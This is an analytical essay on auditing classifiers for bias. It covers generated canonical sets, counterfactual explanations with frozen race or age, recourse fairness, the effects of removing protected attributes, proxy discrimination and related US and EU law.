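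Base rates make the pattern for Caucasians on COMPAS harder to explain. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) counts 1,620 White men among 4,994 male defendants (32%) and 480 White women among 1,173 female defendants (41%). In the positive sets, Caucasians make up 38% of the men and 34% of the women, so Caucasian men are overrepresented relative to their base rate and Caucasian women are underrepresented.

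The difference between 34% and 41% may be chance. Algaba and colleagues set aside 20% of their COMPAS records for testing and trained LUCID-GAN on that 20%. The full dataset has about 6,170 defendants, so the test set includes about 235 women, and the network gives about 147 of them the good outcome. Even if the generator made no errors, a share of 34% among 147 people would have a margin of about eight points either way, just enough to include 41%. The drop from 50% to 33% for African-Americans is too large to explain this way, but interpreting it requires base rates for African-Americans, and the counts in *One-vs.-One Mitigation* put all non-White defendants in one group.

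Age raises the same problem. Caucasians make up 65% of the men in the positive set for people over 45. If older defendants are more often Caucasian than younger ones, even a network that ignored race would produce a higher share of Caucasians in this set than in the set for all ages.

### Fixing two categories at once

Each training mask specifies only one category, so the generator learns to produce women or married people but is never trained to produce married women. The paper's description of the method mentions fixing only "a single category", but the heat maps for married people and for defendants over 45 required fixing two.

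The code in canonical_sets accepts a list of features and their values, and presumably puts two 1s in the mask. The only effect described in its documentation is to "increase the probability" of the chosen values. This may work well enough for common combinations, since the approved men in Adult are mostly married. But Algaba and colleagues don't report how many of each 1,000 records had both values. If some of the "married women" were unmarried, the shares in that column are for a mixed group.

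When Andres Algaba reported his trouble with fixed values in CTGAN, a maintainer of the software suggested generating records without any condition and discarding those that don't match, which ensures that every remaining record has the right values. For a combination that occurs once in 500 records, collecting 1,000 matches would take about half a million attempts, which a trained generator can manage. These records may still be unrealistic in other respects.

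### Rare groups

Algaba and colleagues call the heat maps "an ideal method for tracing potential sources of intersectional discrimination", especially where data are scarce. But generating plenty of records for a rare group doesn't give a tester any more observations of it.

The figures in canonical_sets imply that the Adult test set has about 15,060 complete records. Nine of the data set's 45,222 records describe women of "Other" race who earn over $50,000, so the test set probably contains about three. LUCID-GAN could turn these into a thousand synthetic women, and the random error in any percentage would shrink accordingly, but everything specific to the group would still come from about three people. The problem is worse in smaller samples. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a study from November 2026, uses a version of Adult with 4,522 training records, and the subgroups it audits average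 about 20 records each, of which about five have a high income.

The best reply is that a generator can learn the relation between education, working hours and income from the whole data set, and apply it to a group with only a few members. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* with CTGAN, the design behind LUCID-GAN. They trained it on a model's test records, generated extra records for small groups, and used these to estimate the model's accuracy for each group. They compared the estimates with the accuracy on a much larger set of real records. For combinations of two features, the average error was 11.90 with synthetic records and 20.29 with the original test records.

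Van Breugel and colleagues agree that the generator adds no new information. An estimate from a few real people is correct on average but depends heavily on who happens to be in the test set. The generator helps by smoothing the estimate, using what it has learned from similar people.

A tester looks at Black women separately because the model may treat them in a way that the results for Black people and for women wouldn't predict. A generator that fills gaps by assuming the group resembles everyone else will tend to smooth out that difference, so the test may miss intersectional discrimination. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that synthetic data may fail when a group has only a handful of records.

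They also train several generators and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. With five or ten generators, their intervals contained the true value more often than intervals from resampling the real records. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) reports that, on Covid-19 records, models trained on the output of a single generator did worse for most small groups than models trained on real data, while an ensemble of generators did better. Because LUCID-GAN trains in minutes, repeating its training would be a quick way to see which cells of the heat maps are stable.

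Results from medical imaging are more encouraging, but the generators had more training data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated chest scans for ten combinations of sex and age and used them to test a Covid-19 classifier. On two measures, the classifier's performance ranked the groups in the same order on the synthetic scans as on a large set of real ones. Compared with a small real test set, the synthetic scans gave better estimates for the rarest groups but worse ones for common groups. However, the generator was trained on 62,829 real scans, and the researchers drew the large comparison set from a pool that included them. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) kept its comparison images out of the generator's training.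 For the nine rarest combinations, the average error in estimated performance was 0.023 with synthetic images and 0.074 with a small real test set, on a scale where 1 is perfect performance.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend synthetic groups for ranking but advise against relying on them for absolute estimates. That fits the modest aim of Algaba and colleagues' method, which is to suggest where to look. Imprecise suggestions can still be useful if they identify the right groups. The heat maps can't do that while they show only positive sets, because the largest group will usually have the largest share. Ratios of positive to negative shares would be a fairer guide.

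The tester would then have to use real records to check the groups that stand out. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes statistical tests for this that adapt to the size of each group, and tries them on Adult and COMPAS for every combination of race, age and sex. COMPAS has 36 such combinations, so a test set of about 1,230 defendants averages 34 people per combination.

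## Freezing age and race when explaining a rejection

Approval rates and generated sets describe groups, but someone refused a loan usually wants to know what would have had to be different for the bank to approve it. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have been enough, such as an income $5,000 higher.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set this up as a search. For an applicant x and a desired output y′, the program looks for an invented applicant x′ that minimises

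λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired one, and the program raises λ until the two are close enough. The second term is the distance between the real applicant and the invented one. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This puts changes in income and in the number of credit cards on comparable scales, and the search tends to alter only a few features.

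They tried this on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's prediction to the average. For one Black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the method changed the grade average to 3.4, the exam score to 33.4 and the student's race to white.

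The student cannot change the last item, so later methods usually freeze race. Age is less clear-cut because it changes, though only upwards. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) freezes it on the grounds that waiting many years for a better decision is hardly feasible.

### C-CHVAE: searching among plausible people

Freezing age doesn't make the other suggested changes realistic for someone of that age. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a hypothetical 22-year-old without a college degree who is refused credit. One suggestion is to cut her credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raise her savings from 200 to 600. Another is to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reduce her other loans from five to two. Both keep her age fixed, but very few people like her earn $10,000 a month.

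Their method, C-CHVAE, tries to avoid the second kind of advice by generating free features xᶠ that suit the protected features xᵖ. Its generator is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a person's record into a short list of numbers, z, called a latent code. The decoder takes the code and the protected features and reconstructs the free features. Apart from some extra terms that sort the codes into clusters, training maximises

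E[log p(xᶠ | z, xᵖ)] − KL(q(z | xᶠ, xᵖ) ‖ p(z | xᵖ))

which is a lower bound on log p(xᶠ | xᵖ). The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its codes, q, stray from a simple distribution, p. This keeps the space of codes smooth, so that a small step from one person's code usually leads to the record of another plausible person.

The search takes place in this space:

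1. The encoder converts the rejected applicant's record into a code.
2. The program draws random codes from a thin shell around it.
3. The decoder turns each code into free features, the program attaches the applicant's own protected features, and the model under test makes its decision.
4. If the model approves any of these invented people, the program returns the one whose code is closest to the applicant's. Otherwise it moves the shell outwards and tries again.

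The program also stops if it leaves the range of codes found in the training data, and reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. This means the method found no realistic route to approval for someone of the applicant's age. A tester could count how often this happens in each group.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE with three earlier methods on two credit data sets. In Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict financial distress within two years, they froze age and number of dependants. In the home equity loan data, they froze features such as the age of the oldest account. Neither data set included race. On both, C-CHVAE's suggestions looked more like real creditworthy customers than the other methods' suggestions did. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of outliers differed by as much as 20 percentage points between methods.

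The suggestions were also harder to act on, which Pawelczyk and colleagues measure by how many percentiles a person would have to move on each feature. C-CHVAE required larger total and maximum shifts on Give Me Some Credit, and larger maximum shifts on the home equity data. This makes sense, because the smallest change that flips a model's decision often produces a combination of features that no real person has.

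The model tested on Give Me Some Credit used age as an input, but none of the explanations could show what difference age made because the search never varied it.

### FCx: putting race back afterwards

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) also uses an autoencoder, but the encoder receives only the changeable features and the desired decision, not immutable attributes such as race. The decoder produces new changeable features, and the program then adds the person's own race back and passes the complete record to the model under test. Age counts as changeable, but training penalizes any suggestion that makes someone younger. One version, FCx-U, has only this rule, while another, FCx-B, also requires people who gain a higher level of education to get older.

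A generator that leaves race out learns what is plausible for people in general. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data*, criticise earlier methods that force immutable values back in, because the completed record may be unlike anything in the data. If a generator treated sex this way, it could suggest "Husband" for a rejected applicant who is a woman, because her sex would be restored only after the suggestion was made.

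C-CHVAE's approach can stereotype applicants. If few women in the training data are managers, a generator that takes sex into account will tend not to suggest a management job to a woman, even if the model would approve her in one. FCx can't stereotype this directly, although changeable features may still reveal an applicant's sex.

Markou and colleagues tested both methods on four data sets. The outlier score in the table is about 1 for a typical record and higher for an isolated one. The rule in the last column is that age must not fall or, for Law School, that the entrance exam score must not fall.

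| Data set (FCx-U / C-CHVAE) | Suggestions that reverse the decision | Outlier score | Suggestions that obey the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100% / 100% | 1.11 / 16.14 | 75% / 48% |
| KDD Census | 100% / 48% | 1.92 / 1.12 | 94% / 99% |
| Law School | 100% / 100% | 1.00 / 34.80 | 93% / 73% |
| Folktables | 100% / 100% | 1.02 / 1.00 | 91% / 27% |

Neither method consistently gives more plausible suggestions. FCx has much lower outlier scores on Adult and Law School, and C-CHVAE has lower scores on the other two datasets. These scores can't settle Zhang and colleagues' objection, because Markou and colleagues compare suggestions with other suggestions. A test of the objection would compare each completed record with those of real people of the same race.

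The last column is unfair to C-CHVAE. With age frozen, as Pawelczyk and colleagues intended, the method could never suggest a lower age, so the comparison must have let age vary. FCx doesn't guarantee feasible advice either, despite the promise in its abstract. On the Adult dataset, a quarter of FCx-U's suggestions break the one rule it was trained on, though some of these may be tiny decreases in age that rounding would remove.

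### The missing reason

A lender takes an applicant's income in tens of thousands, subtracts 2 if the applicant belongs to group B, and approves the loan if the result is at least 5. An applicant from group B who earns 50,000 scores 3 and is rejected. With the group frozen, the explanation is that an income of 70,000 would have been enough, although an applicant from group A needs only 50,000.

The advice is correct, and the applicant may be able to follow it. But the explanation leaves out the applicant's group, which is the only reason this person was rejected and the other was not. A lender that required 70,000 from everyone would give the same explanation.

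FCx would also have difficulty with this lender, because its generator can't distinguish two applicants who both earn 40,000 and differ only in their group. It draws suggestions for both from the same distribution, but the applicant in A needs to earn 50,000 and the one in B needs 70,000. The suggested incomes will therefore be higher than necessary for members of A or too low for members of B.

Letting the group vary would help some applicants discover the penalty. Suppose the search counts a change of group as equal to 10,000 of income. For a member of B who earns 55,000, changing group is a smaller change than raising income to the threshold, so the explanation reveals the penalty. A member of B who earns 68,000 needs only 2,000 more, so the explanation again leaves out the group. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended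 on race, one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

### CERTIFAI: running the search twice

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) run the same search twice in *CERTIFAI*, first with the attribute frozen and then with it free to change. If the second run finds a much closer counterfactual, the applicant's race or sex counted against them.

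CERTIFAI searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts from random records that get the other decision, keeps those closest to the applicant, randomly alters some and swaps features between others, and repeats this for hundreds of generations. A record's fitness is 1 divided by its distance from the applicant, so closer records score higher.

Sharma and colleagues ran both searches for 100 people in the Adult dataset whom a neural network had correctly classed as low earners. They report the results for three of them. Freeing race raised the first person's fitness from 0.63 to 0.87, so the required change shrank by 28%. Freeing sex shrank the second person's required change by 34%. The third person's fitness stayed at 0.81 when race was free, which they take as a sign that the model was fair.

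The first two results are good evidence if the searches worked. When a model ignores race, changing race only adds to the distance, so letting the search change it can't help. A random search may do better on one run than another by luck, and repeating each search would rule this out. The third result is much weaker evidence. Under the lender's rule above, a member of B who earns 68,000 needs the same extra 2,000 in both runs, despite the penalty.

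It would also help to know how many of the 100 resembled the first two. Sharma and colleagues report a test accuracy of 99.2% for the network, which is odd because about 84% is typical for Adult. Information about the correct answers may have leaked into the inputs.

CERTIFAI can also compare groups with the attribute frozen. Sharma and colleagues define a group's burden as the average distance between its rejected members and their counterfactuals. On the Adult dataset, the burden was higher for Black people and for those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining races.

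Burden can reveal a difference between groups that a single explanation hides. Among applicants who earn 40,000, the lender's rule requires 10,000 more from members of A and 30,000 more from members of B. But a group's average also depends on who was rejected. If rejected members of A earn 40,000 on average and rejected members of B earn 60,000, both groups need another 10,000 on average, and comparing them doesn't reveal the penalty on B. Burden can also differ when the rule is the same for everyone. If a lender requires 50,000 from all applicants, and rejected members earn 45,000 on average in A and 35,000 in B, the burden on B is three times the burden on A. Comparing applicants with similar finances avoids both errors.

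### Equal recourse

Recourse is a person's ability to reverse a decision. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested whether models with more equal approval rates also offer more equal recourse. They froze the protected attribute and generated 3,357 counterfactuals, using five data sets, three kinds of model and three search methods.

Making predictions fairer did not reliably make recourse fairer. Reweighting the training data, a common remedy, moved approval or true positive rates closer together on several data sets, but the average gap in distance between the groups rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another remedy duplicates or drops training cases near the decision boundary, and Cavus and Yardimci recommend it as good for both kinds of fairness. But on Adult, with logistic regression, it raised women's approval rate from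 0.32 to 1.12 times men's, and among people who really were high earners, women went from 0.93 to 1.77 times as likely as men to be approved, far outside the range that the study counts as fair.

The gap also depended on the search method. What-If, which picks the nearest approved person already in the data, put significantly more of the burden on disadvantaged groups. An evolutionary method that can generate new records brought the gap in distance close to zero on all five data sets. A tester who finds unequal recourse with a single method may therefore be seeing an effect of the search method. Cavus and Yardimci found no significant difference between types of model, but the result for distance was borderline (p = 0.058), and five data sets are too few to rule out a difference.

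Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, build equality into the advice. Their program produces a short list of possible changes for everyone and aims to satisfy two conditions:

- **Equal effectiveness:** about the same share of each group can reverse the decision with something on the list.
- **Equal choice of recourse:** the same number of changes on the list work for each group, where a change "works" if it helps at least 60% of the group's rejected members.

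With race frozen, at least 97% of each racial group in the Adult data set could reverse the decision in every version of the test. In one version on Alzheimer's disease data, 87% of one sex and 83% of the other could do so. Both groups had the same number of working changes on every data set.

These conditions can hold even when a model discriminates. If the lender's rejected applicants all earn at least 40,000, the single suggestion "earn 30,000 more" works for everyone in both groups, although members of A never need more than 10,000. Ezzeddine and colleagues recognize that fair-looking explanations could hide an unfair model. They train their models for fairness first and also compare the groups' average distances, which were mostly very similar.

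A high success rate also means little if people can't actually change the features treated as changeable. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' criminal justice data, one of the two such features is a person's age at their latest arrest, which can change only if they are arrested again.

People in different groups may be able to change different things. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) models this with partly synthetic loan data. In one scenario, 90% of white applicants and 5% of the others have a privileged set of options. An audit that assumes everyone can change the same things would miss the resulting disadvantage. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, also reports earlier research finding that small errors in a person's record are more likely to invalidate the advice given to minority groups.

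### Changeable proxies

When race is frozen, the search can still change proxies for race. If the lender replaced its penalty for group B with a penalty for certain postal codes, the search could return moving house as the change that would get a rejected applicant approved. This looks like actionable advice, but it amounts to telling a member of B to live where members of A live.

Altmeyer and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, which uses counterfactuals during training to make a model rely less on frozen features. They write that even if a model's owner protects every immutable feature, changeable features may carry enough of the same information to undo the protection. Income and education are often such proxies, so freezing the proxies as well would leave applicants with little to act on.

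Their results also show that easier recourse does not prove that a model relies less on age. On Give Me Some Credit, their training made the required changes 66% smaller on average, but the model's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On credit card default data, sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, while the required changes grew by 18%.

A tester can still look for proxies in the explanations. If rejected members of B are often told to change their postal code and rejected members of A rarely are, the postal code is worth checking as a possible proxy. PreCoF, a method by Goethals and colleagues, compares explanations in this way after removing the protected attribute from the model.

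## Removing race and sex from a model's inputs

A lender that wants to keep race out of its decisions can delete race from the data and retrain the model. Hardt and colleagues predicted that this would achieve little, because other features still reveal the attribute. Several research groups have tested this prediction by retraining models and measuring what changed.

Algaba and colleagues retrained their two neural networks without race and sex. They report similar accuracy on both data sets and similar approval and true positive rates for each group, but give no new figures. They then trained LUCID-GAN on the new predictions. It could still generate a race and a sex for each invented person because the researchers left both in its training records.

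On COMPAS, the difference between men and women in the canonical sets almost vanished, while the differences between races stayed much the same. Algaba and colleagues suggest that the original network discriminated directly by sex, and that its racial discrimination came partly from using race directly and partly from proxies. On Adult, the differences by sex and race both remained.

The COMPAS result for sex is hard to reconcile with the approval rates. If the new network still approves about 54% of men and 63% of women, women should make up about 22% of the approved defendants and 16% of the rejected ones. Perhaps the rates were less similar than the paper implies, or the near-certain predictions in the canonical sets follow a different pattern from ordinary approvals. Chance could also contribute, since the comparison involves one network and one generator of each kind. The result for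 race doesn't show direct use of race either, because the new network still receives age, charge and prior offences, which could account for the whole difference.

The explanation is simpler for Adult, where the network kept marital status and relationship among its inputs. A record that lists someone as a husband reveals his sex.

Also deleting features that correlate strongly with sex doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still infer sex from the rest. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, trained classifiers to predict a person's sex from the remaining features. With sex and marital status deleted from the Adult dataset, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.94, which means it rates a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 94% of the time. The researchers then deleted age, race and every feature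 that correlated strongly with a sensitive one. The best AUC was still 0.80, with only six features left, including education, occupation and weekly hours.

### PreCoF: comparing the reasons for rejection

A model without sex as an input may still reject more women than men. PreCoF, a method by Goethals and colleagues, uses counterfactual explanations to look for the features responsible.

It starts with explicit bias, where the model uses the attribute itself. The tester trains the model with the attribute included, then applies the switching test to each rejected person.

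Implicit bias corresponds to indirect discrimination. To find it, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Delete the attribute and retrain the model, but keep a separate record of who belongs to which group.
2. Take each rejected person and change one feature at a time, trying a standard set of values. These are the deciles of a numerical feature, or up to ten of the most common categories.
3. Note each feature for which one of these changes reverses the decision.
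4. For each feature, calculate the share of rejected women for whom it reverses the decision, and subtract the same share for rejected men.

A feature with a large positive result holds back women more often than men. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented pupils and a model that fails anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The model fails four of the five girls, all of whom would pass if they attended School 1, and three of the five boys, only one of whom would. School therefore scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobby correlates with sex more strongly than school does, but it scores zero because the model doesn't use it.

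That is an advantage over methods that look for features to "explain" a gap in the data. When Goethals and colleagues apply one such method to the same pupils, it attributes the entire gap between boys and girls to their hobbies.

They then tested random forests, which combine many decision trees, on five real data sets. Each gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

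| Data set and attribute | Decisions reversed by switching the attribute | Feature with the highest PreCoF score | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it | Gap without that feature either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia, foreign or local | 7 foreigners, no locals | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
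| Crime and Communities, Black or other communities | None | Share of children born to unmarried parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Student Performance, sex | 3 boys, no girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law school, race | 45 non-white students, 3 white students | Entrance exam score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

Removing the attribute narrowed the gap on three data sets, so removal can help. It lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on the student data and changed it by less than half a point on the other data sets.

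On the Adult dataset, the model's explanations listed being married as a change that would have led to a high predicted income much more often for women than for men. For women, they also often listed becoming a "Husband". Removing marital status barely changed the gap, presumably because the relationship feature carries much of the same information. In the Catalan data, national group is almost the same as foreign status, and removing both nearly eliminated the gap.

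Removing sex from the inputs made the model's predictions less favourable to girls in the student data. At each of the two schools, girls had higher average grades than boys, but more of them attended the school with lower grades. With sex as an input, the model can account for the girls' better results, and without it the model underrates them. However, the change involves few pupils. If the test set had 82 boys and 113 girls, which fits the reported rates, the gap between them widened because three more boys and four fewer girls received a favourable prediction.

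Goethals and colleagues don't require the suggested changes to be realistic. They imagine an employer's data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A method such as C-CHVAE, which searches only among plausible people, could never suggest that a woman should be taller, so it wouldn't reveal that the model rejects women for their height.

PreCoF changes only one feature at a time, so if most rejected members of a group are far from approval, no single change will get them approved, and every feature will score low for that group. On a version of the COMPAS data, every feature appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who were not African-American, because the rejected defendants in that group were closer to the threshold. The results also depend on the threshold. In a test where the researchers had planted a proxy, PreCoF missed it at a threshold of 0.5 but ranked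 it first at 0.7 and 0.8.

Cornacchia and colleagues also use counterfactuals, but pass them to their sex classifier. For each rejected woman, they generate 100 versions of her record that the model would approve, and count how many the classifier labels male. With seven ordinary models on Adult, the classifier labeled 77% to 81% of the women's new records male, but only 7% to 10% of the men's new records female.

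They interpret this as hidden discrimination. But about 85% of the high earners in the Adult dataset are men, so a record that qualifies as a high earner will tend to look male even if the model predicts income perfectly. The result can also depend heavily on how the program searches for new records. For one model trained to reduce bias, the difference between women and men was 8 points when the program invented the records and 54 points when it picked them from real people. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that removing sex did not make the models fairer, but none of their models took sex as an input, so they could not compare models with and without it.

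### Why other features gain weight

A linear model shows exactly what happens when the attribute goes. Suppose that a repayment score y depends on credit history x and group a, where a is 0 for group A and 1 for group B:

y = b₁·x + b₂·a + noise

If a lender fits a straight line to x alone, by least squares, the weight on x is Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Substituting the formula for y gives

weight on x = b₁ + b₂·Cov(x, a)/Var(x)

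Economists call the second term omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the group makes no difference to repayment once history is known, or if history doesn't correlate with the group.

Let b₁ be 1 and b₂ be −2, so members of B score 2 points lower than members of A with the same history. Half the applicants belong to each group. Histories average 1 in A and 0 in B, with a variance of 1 within each group. Then Cov(x, a) is −0.25, Var(x) is 1.25, and their ratio is −0.2. The weight on history rises from 1 to 1 + (−2)(−0.2) = 1.4.

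A short history now counts against applicants both because it predicts worse repayment and because it suggests that they belong to B. This also harms members of A with short histories, because the model partly treats them as members of B.

The weight can also fall. In the student data, girls do better than boys at the same school but more often attend the weaker one, so removing sex from a linear model would reduce the weight on school. Girls would still be worse off, because the model could no longer account for their higher grades.

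### Training with the attribute, then fixing it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to avoid these proxy effects. The lender includes the attribute when training the model, so that the weight on history stays at 1. To make predictions, the lender then gives everyone the same value for the attribute, such as the average.

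In the example, the average of a is 0.5, so the prediction becomes x − 2 × 0.5 = x − 1. Both this method and removal treat two applicants with the same history alike, whatever their group. But removal deletes the attribute before the model can learn the separate effect of history, while Pope and Sydnor set the attribute to its average after training. They also leave each applicant's other features unchanged, unlike a tester who fixes an attribute in a generator.

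| Model | Prediction | Average gap between A and B | Mean squared error, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses history and group | x − 2a | 3 | 0 |
| Group removed | 1.4x − 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Pope and Sydnor | x − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group and history removed | −0.5 for everyone | 0 | 3.25 |

The remaining gap of 1 comes from history alone. Removing the group leaves a gap of 1.4, of which 0.4 is a proxy effect.

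Pope and Sydnor say their method preserves more accuracy than banning contentious variables outright, and the last two rows of the table are consistent with this. The method is slightly less accurate than simply removing the group, because the proxy effect helps to predict repayment, so a lender interested only in accuracy would have no reason to adopt it.

The method also can't correct a history that reflects discrimination. If members of B have short histories because banks used to turn them away, the gap of 1 remains. In models where history matters more in one group than in the other, the result also depends on which common value the lender chooses.

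In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) tried this approach on data from New York City's pretrial system, where judges decide whom to detain before trial. They also trained a model on white defendants alone and applied it to everyone. Both approaches substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

### The case for and against removal

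The main advantage of removal is that the model can't use the attribute directly. A model without race among its inputs can't give two otherwise identical applicants different decisions because of their race, so removal would have prevented all 48 reversals in the law school data. Removal is also easy to verify. An inspector can read the list of inputs without understanding how the model works, while checking Pope and Sydnor's method requires looking at both the training and the predictions.

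Removal also fits the mainstream legal view in US criminal justice, which Yang and Dobbie describe as holding that algorithms should not use protected characteristics directly. The consensus is strongest on race. They cite *Buck v. Davis* (2017), in which the Supreme Court said a state could not argue that a defendant was likely to be dangerous because of his race. A minority of scholars disagreed, including J.C. Oleson, who argued that race could be a "plus factor" in sentencing, as it then was in university admissions. That analogy has been much weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

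The main objection to removing race and sex is that other inputs can act as proxies for them. Removing the proxies too can reduce accuracy. A 1987 study that Yang and Dobbie cite found that leaving out factors correlated with race made predictions of reoffending 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, show that removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs may change none of its decisions about real people. In the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, every unmarried person who wants a car loan is a man. Suppose one lender approves unmarried men who want a car loan, and another approves all unmarried people who want one. They make the same decision about every applicant in the data, although only the first uses sex. Changing an applicant's sex would reveal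 the difference, but only by inventing an unmarried woman who wants a car loan. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of models can always be constructed when a proxy reveals the protected attribute for some of the people in the data.

They would call the second lender's rule proxy discrimination, because everyone it approves is a man. That seems too strict when the pattern is in the data by chance. Single women do buy cars, and the second lender would approve them if they applied.

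A lender that deletes the attribute from its records altogether also makes bias harder to find. Running PreCoF requires knowing which rejected applicants are women, and Pope and Sydnor's method requires the attribute for training.

### Rules on using protected data

A law can forbid the use of race in decisions and still allow a tester to hold records of it. Cornacchia and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write that current regulations require developers to discard sensitive features.

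In the US, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race or sex, or to use either in scoring them. Mortgage lenders, however, have to collect this information for monitoring, and any lender may ask for it as part of a self-test, a study designed specifically to check its own compliance. Pope and Sydnor's method may be unlawful for lenders, because the regulation bars them from taking race into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants", and a court could decide that this includes training the model.

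US law gives less guidance on how much a permitted feature may reveal about a person's race or sex. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law review article, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop limits on how strong a proxy may be. Under its proposal, plaintiffs would have to show that a less discriminatory algorithm was available, provided they could get the data to test one.

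The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not to age or sex. Article 22 forbids fully automated decisions with significant effects from relying on specially protected data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the decision-maker must have suitable safeguards.

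Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. One condition is that the provider could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Providers therefore have a legal reason to consider synthetic applicants before using real people's records.

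### Same decision, different reasons

Two applicants from different groups can get the same decision for different reasons. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) looks for this in credit models, including some trained to treat groups equally.

For each applicant, Popoola and Sheppard find a real person in the other group with the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They then use integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its input features. The method follows a straight line from a reference record to the applicant's record and adds up how much each feature changes the output along that line. They use the same reference record for both people, because separate ones would introduce differences between the groups into the comparison. They then scale the two lists of contributions to the same length and measure the distance between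 them. The score runs from 0, for identical proportions, to 1, for opposite ones.

On the German Credit data, an ordinary neural network gave the same decision for different reasons in 68% of cases. With three of the five standard fairness methods tested, the share was about 90%. On US mortgage data from 2024, the share was about half for the ordinary network and for all five methods.

The German results provide little evidence about fair models because the models weren't fair. With those three methods, the groups' error rates still differed by 18 to 34 percentage points, compared with 21 for the ordinary network. The mortgage results are better evidence because the ordinary network's error rates for white and non-white applicants differed by less than one percentage point, yet 51% of cases fell into this category.

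A model can apply the same standard to two applicants even when their inputs contribute differently to the result. Suppose a model adds up income and savings. One applicant has 2 units of income and 1 of savings, and the other has 1 of income and 2 of savings. The model applies the same formula to both, and each gets a total of 3. With a reference record of zero income and savings, their contributions still differ enough for a score of 0.32.

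Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between the matched people can raise the score, but argue that good matches keep this effect small. Their synthetic data suggest it can be large. They made creditworthiness depend only on financial features unrelated to the group, and 39% of the ordinary network's cases still fell into the "different reasons" category.

The paper also classifies such cases as disparate treatment under US lending law. This interpretation is the paper's own, and it is weak if the model applies a single formula to everyone. The paper doesn't make clear whether the networks received the protected attribute as an input, which would matter a great deal to a court.

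Popoola and Sheppard then trained networks with a penalty for inconsistent reasons. The share of cases that got the same decision for different reasons fell to 17% on the German data and 1% on the mortgage data. The gap in error rates fell to zero in one version on the German data that had this penalty but none for unequal error rates. They take this as a sign that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fairer outcomes.

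A simpler explanation is that the network approved everyone. A model that approves every applicant has no gap in error rates. Because about 70% of the applicants in the German data are good credit risks, it also has an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.8235. Popoola and Sheppard report both figures for this version of the network.

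## Synthetic faces with race and sex controlled, and errors from the generator

Removing race from the input is impractical for face classifiers, which guess a person's gender or detect a smile, for example. A lender can delete the race column from a table, but in a photograph the signs of race, sex and age are spread across the whole face and often the hair and clothes. A tester can still fix or switch race, but the generator has to produce convincing faces and, for switching, keep the rest of the picture unchanged.

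### Searching for faces that commercial systems get wrong

In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested commercial systems from IBM and SightEngine on generated faces, fixing the race and gender of each face. Their generator, a GAN, took a race, a gender and 100 random numbers, and returned a small portrait. They trained it on 20,000 photographs of celebrities, 5,000 from each of four groups: Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and White. They used nationality as a proxy for race, so all the White celebrities were Australian.

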